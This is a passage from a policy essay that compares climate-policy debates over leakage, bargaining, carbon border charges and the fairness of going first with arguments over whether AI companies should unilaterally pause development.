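| Oil production, high estimate of replacement | 80% | 20 |
| Hydropowered aluminium, replaced by coal-powered | 400% | −300 |

The general estimates for countries are far below the complete replacement that would make the futility argument correct. The smelter shows that the perversity argument can be right about one product even when it is wrong about a country's total emissions, so a government that wants to cut emissions has to choose carefully which ones to cut.

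### Cutting before the bargain

Leakage comes from markets, but an early cut can also affect negotiations. The economist Michael Hoel found in 1991 that when countries never reach an agreement, one country's extra cut may lead others to emit somewhat more, but total emissions still fall. When they do bargain, an extra cut made beforehand can weaken the agreement so much that total emissions end up higher than if the country had waited.

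A simplified example, which is not Hoel's own model, shows how an unconditional cut can lead to higher total emissions. Countries A and B each emit 100 units, and B will cut one unit for every unit that A offers to cut in return. A is willing to cut up to 30. If A offers all 30 in the talks, both countries cut 30 and the total is 140. If A has already cut 20 unconditionally, it can offer only 10 more, so B cuts 10 and the total is 160.

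| | Talks succeed | Talks fail |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits for the talks** | 140 | 200 |
| **A cuts 20 first** | 160 | 180 |

If the talks are equally likely to succeed whether A cuts first or waits, A should cut first when that chance is below 50% and wait when it is above. If the talks are going nowhere, waiting gives up a real reduction and gains nothing. The result also changes if A's early cut makes B more willing to negotiate, as reassurance sometimes does. For example, if waiting gave the talks a 60% chance, the expected total would be 164, and cutting first would match that only if A's example raised the chance to 80%.

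Hoel's result is a reason to make early restraint conditional, because A can use a cut in bargaining if it can credibly threaten to reverse it. The American pause that Lifland and colleagues propose is conditional in this way, since it would lapse if talks with China failed. A company that gave its research staff to its rivals and sold its chips could not credibly threaten to reverse its restraint.

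### Whether others followed

When the EU opened its carbon market in 2005, carbon prices covered about 5% of the world's emissions. By 2025, according to the World Bank, 80 carbon taxes and markets covered about 28%. Other governments might have introduced carbon prices without a European example, but Linsenmeier and colleagues (2023) found that a country is more likely to adopt one after countries with close ties to it have done so. They estimated that, for many countries, this influence, the opposite of leakage, could cut emissions abroad by more than the carbon price directly cuts them at home. Such estimates are uncertain because neighbours and trading partners often face the same pressures at the same time.

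Early movers can also make it cheaper to follow them. In 2000, when solar power was very expensive, Germany began paying generous prices for it. The demand helped manufacturers, increasingly in China, build bigger factories and learn to make panels at a fraction of the cost. Even countries with no interest in Germany's moral example then bought the panels because they were cheap.

The EU's carbon border charge works through self-interest as well. Since January 2026, it has applied to imports of steel, aluminium, cement, fertiliser, hydrogen and electricity, and it gives credit for any carbon price already paid abroad. A foreign government can therefore collect the money itself or let the EU have it. Turkey, which sells more to the EU than to anyone else, passed a climate law in 2025 that provides for a carbon market, and its government cited the border charge as one reason. China extended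 its own carbon market to steel, cement and aluminium in the same year. India and Russia have objected to the charge as disguised protectionism, and Russia has taken a complaint to the World Trade Organization.

The timing suggests that the charge hurried some governments along, but it is hard to say more because China had already been planning for years to extend its market. Some countries that move first also later withdraw their measures. Australia repealed its carbon price in 2014, Canada dropped its consumer carbon charge in 2025, and the United States repealed most of its limits on power plants in September 2026. The most effective European measures not only set an example but also changed what other countries gained by polluting.

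### The fairness of going first

Even when going first would help, a country may complain that it is unfair to bear the cost while others do nothing. In *Failing International Climate Politics and the Fairness of Going First* (2014), the political theorist Aaron Maltais argued that the best hope of breaking the deadlock was for economically powerful states to cut emissions rapidly and show that they could stay prosperous. He accepted that the costs and risks might be large, but defended going first against the charge of unfairness. Rich countries also have less reason to complain than most, since they have emitted more in the past and can better afford to stop.

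A related dispute is over who should make up for countries that don't comply. Suppose ten countries each ought to cut emissions by 10 units, and four refuse. The other six could cut 10 each and leave the total 40 units short, or make up the shortfall by cutting almost 17 each.

The philosopher Liam Murphy argued in *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* (2000) that a duty to do good should not demand more sacrifice from someone than it would if everybody complied. David Miller similarly thinks that justice requires people to do only their fair share, and that those who don't do theirs remain responsible for the shortfall. Anja Karnein and others disagree. Suppose two people come across two drowning children, and one person walks away after the other has saved the first child. It would be monstrous for the rescuer to leave the second child because he had already done his share. The other person's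 refusal is unfair to the rescuer, but the child is not to blame for it.

The drowning child example strongly supports doing more when the extra burden is modest. It is less clear that the six countries must keep increasing their cuts as more of the others refuse. But neither side's argument excuses a country from cutting its fair share of 10 just because others refuse, even if it may not have to cut 17.

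Murphy's limit applies to AI companies in a less obvious way, because it limits the size of the sacrifice. If a joint pause would cost a company $10 billion and dropping out alone would cost it $200 billion, Murphy's view would not require the company to drop out in order to do good. It would still require the company to sacrifice up to $10 billion if its restraint would help. A company that risks causing the harm itself can't rely on this limit so easily, since it applies to duties to help and not to duties to avoid harming people.

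### Emissions and races compared

Each tonne of carbon dioxide adds to warming, regardless of who emits it or what others do. The risks from AI developers may add up in the same way, but not if only the winner of the race can cause a catastrophe.

The difference appears when one of five parties stops. In the emissions example, that party produces a fifth of the total, and leakage is 15%. The AI example is the earlier one of five developers, each with a 10% risk, and the other four continue as before.

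| Type of harm | Before one party stops | After | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual emissions | 100 | 83 | 17% |
| AI catastrophe, any developer can cause it, independent risks | 41.0% | 34.4% | 16% |
| AI catastrophe, only the winner can cause it | 10% | 10% | None |

The comparison with climate policy therefore works well for the second row and badly for the third. People who use *Urgenda* to argue that every AI company must stop are assuming that each company adds to the total risk, while those who say stopping is useless because another company would win are assuming that it doesn't. Both may be right about different dangers from the same technology, in which case a company that stops reduces some risks but not others.

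A race also gives rivals more reason to respond. When a country emits less, others gain slightly cheaper fuel and some extra business, but when a front-runner in AI stops, the next company may gain first place, and with it investors, staff and perhaps lasting power. Replacement could be far higher than 15%, although the estimates for oil suggest that it will rarely be complete when the resources are scarce. It also matters more who takes over in AI, because a careless winner could be much worse than a careful one. A tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet equally whichever country emits it, so the perversity argument has little place in climate policy outside cases like the smelter.

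Climate policy also has no finish line. A country that cuts its emissions this year can still negotiate, invent and set an example in ten years, and later cuts elsewhere will still be useful. A company that drops out of the race, by contrast, may have no influence left by the time its rivals are ready to negotiate, and negotiating will be pointless if one of them has already built something uncontrollable.

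In other respects, AI companies have less of an excuse than motorists. Johnson's argument covers only people whose own use is too small to harm the commons, which excludes a company that believes its next system has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. Such a company also has far fewer parties to persuade. Almost 200 countries take part in climate talks, whereas a handful of companies and two governments could stop most of the race to superintelligence.

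Governments could also try something like the border charge. A large country that slowed its own developers could bar foreign models from its market unless their makers accepted the same limits, and could refuse to sell those makers chips. A company that stops alone can do neither. But the border charge works because steel has to pass through a port, while a model's weights can be sent across a border as a file. A rival that expects to win the race outright may also not care about losing customers.
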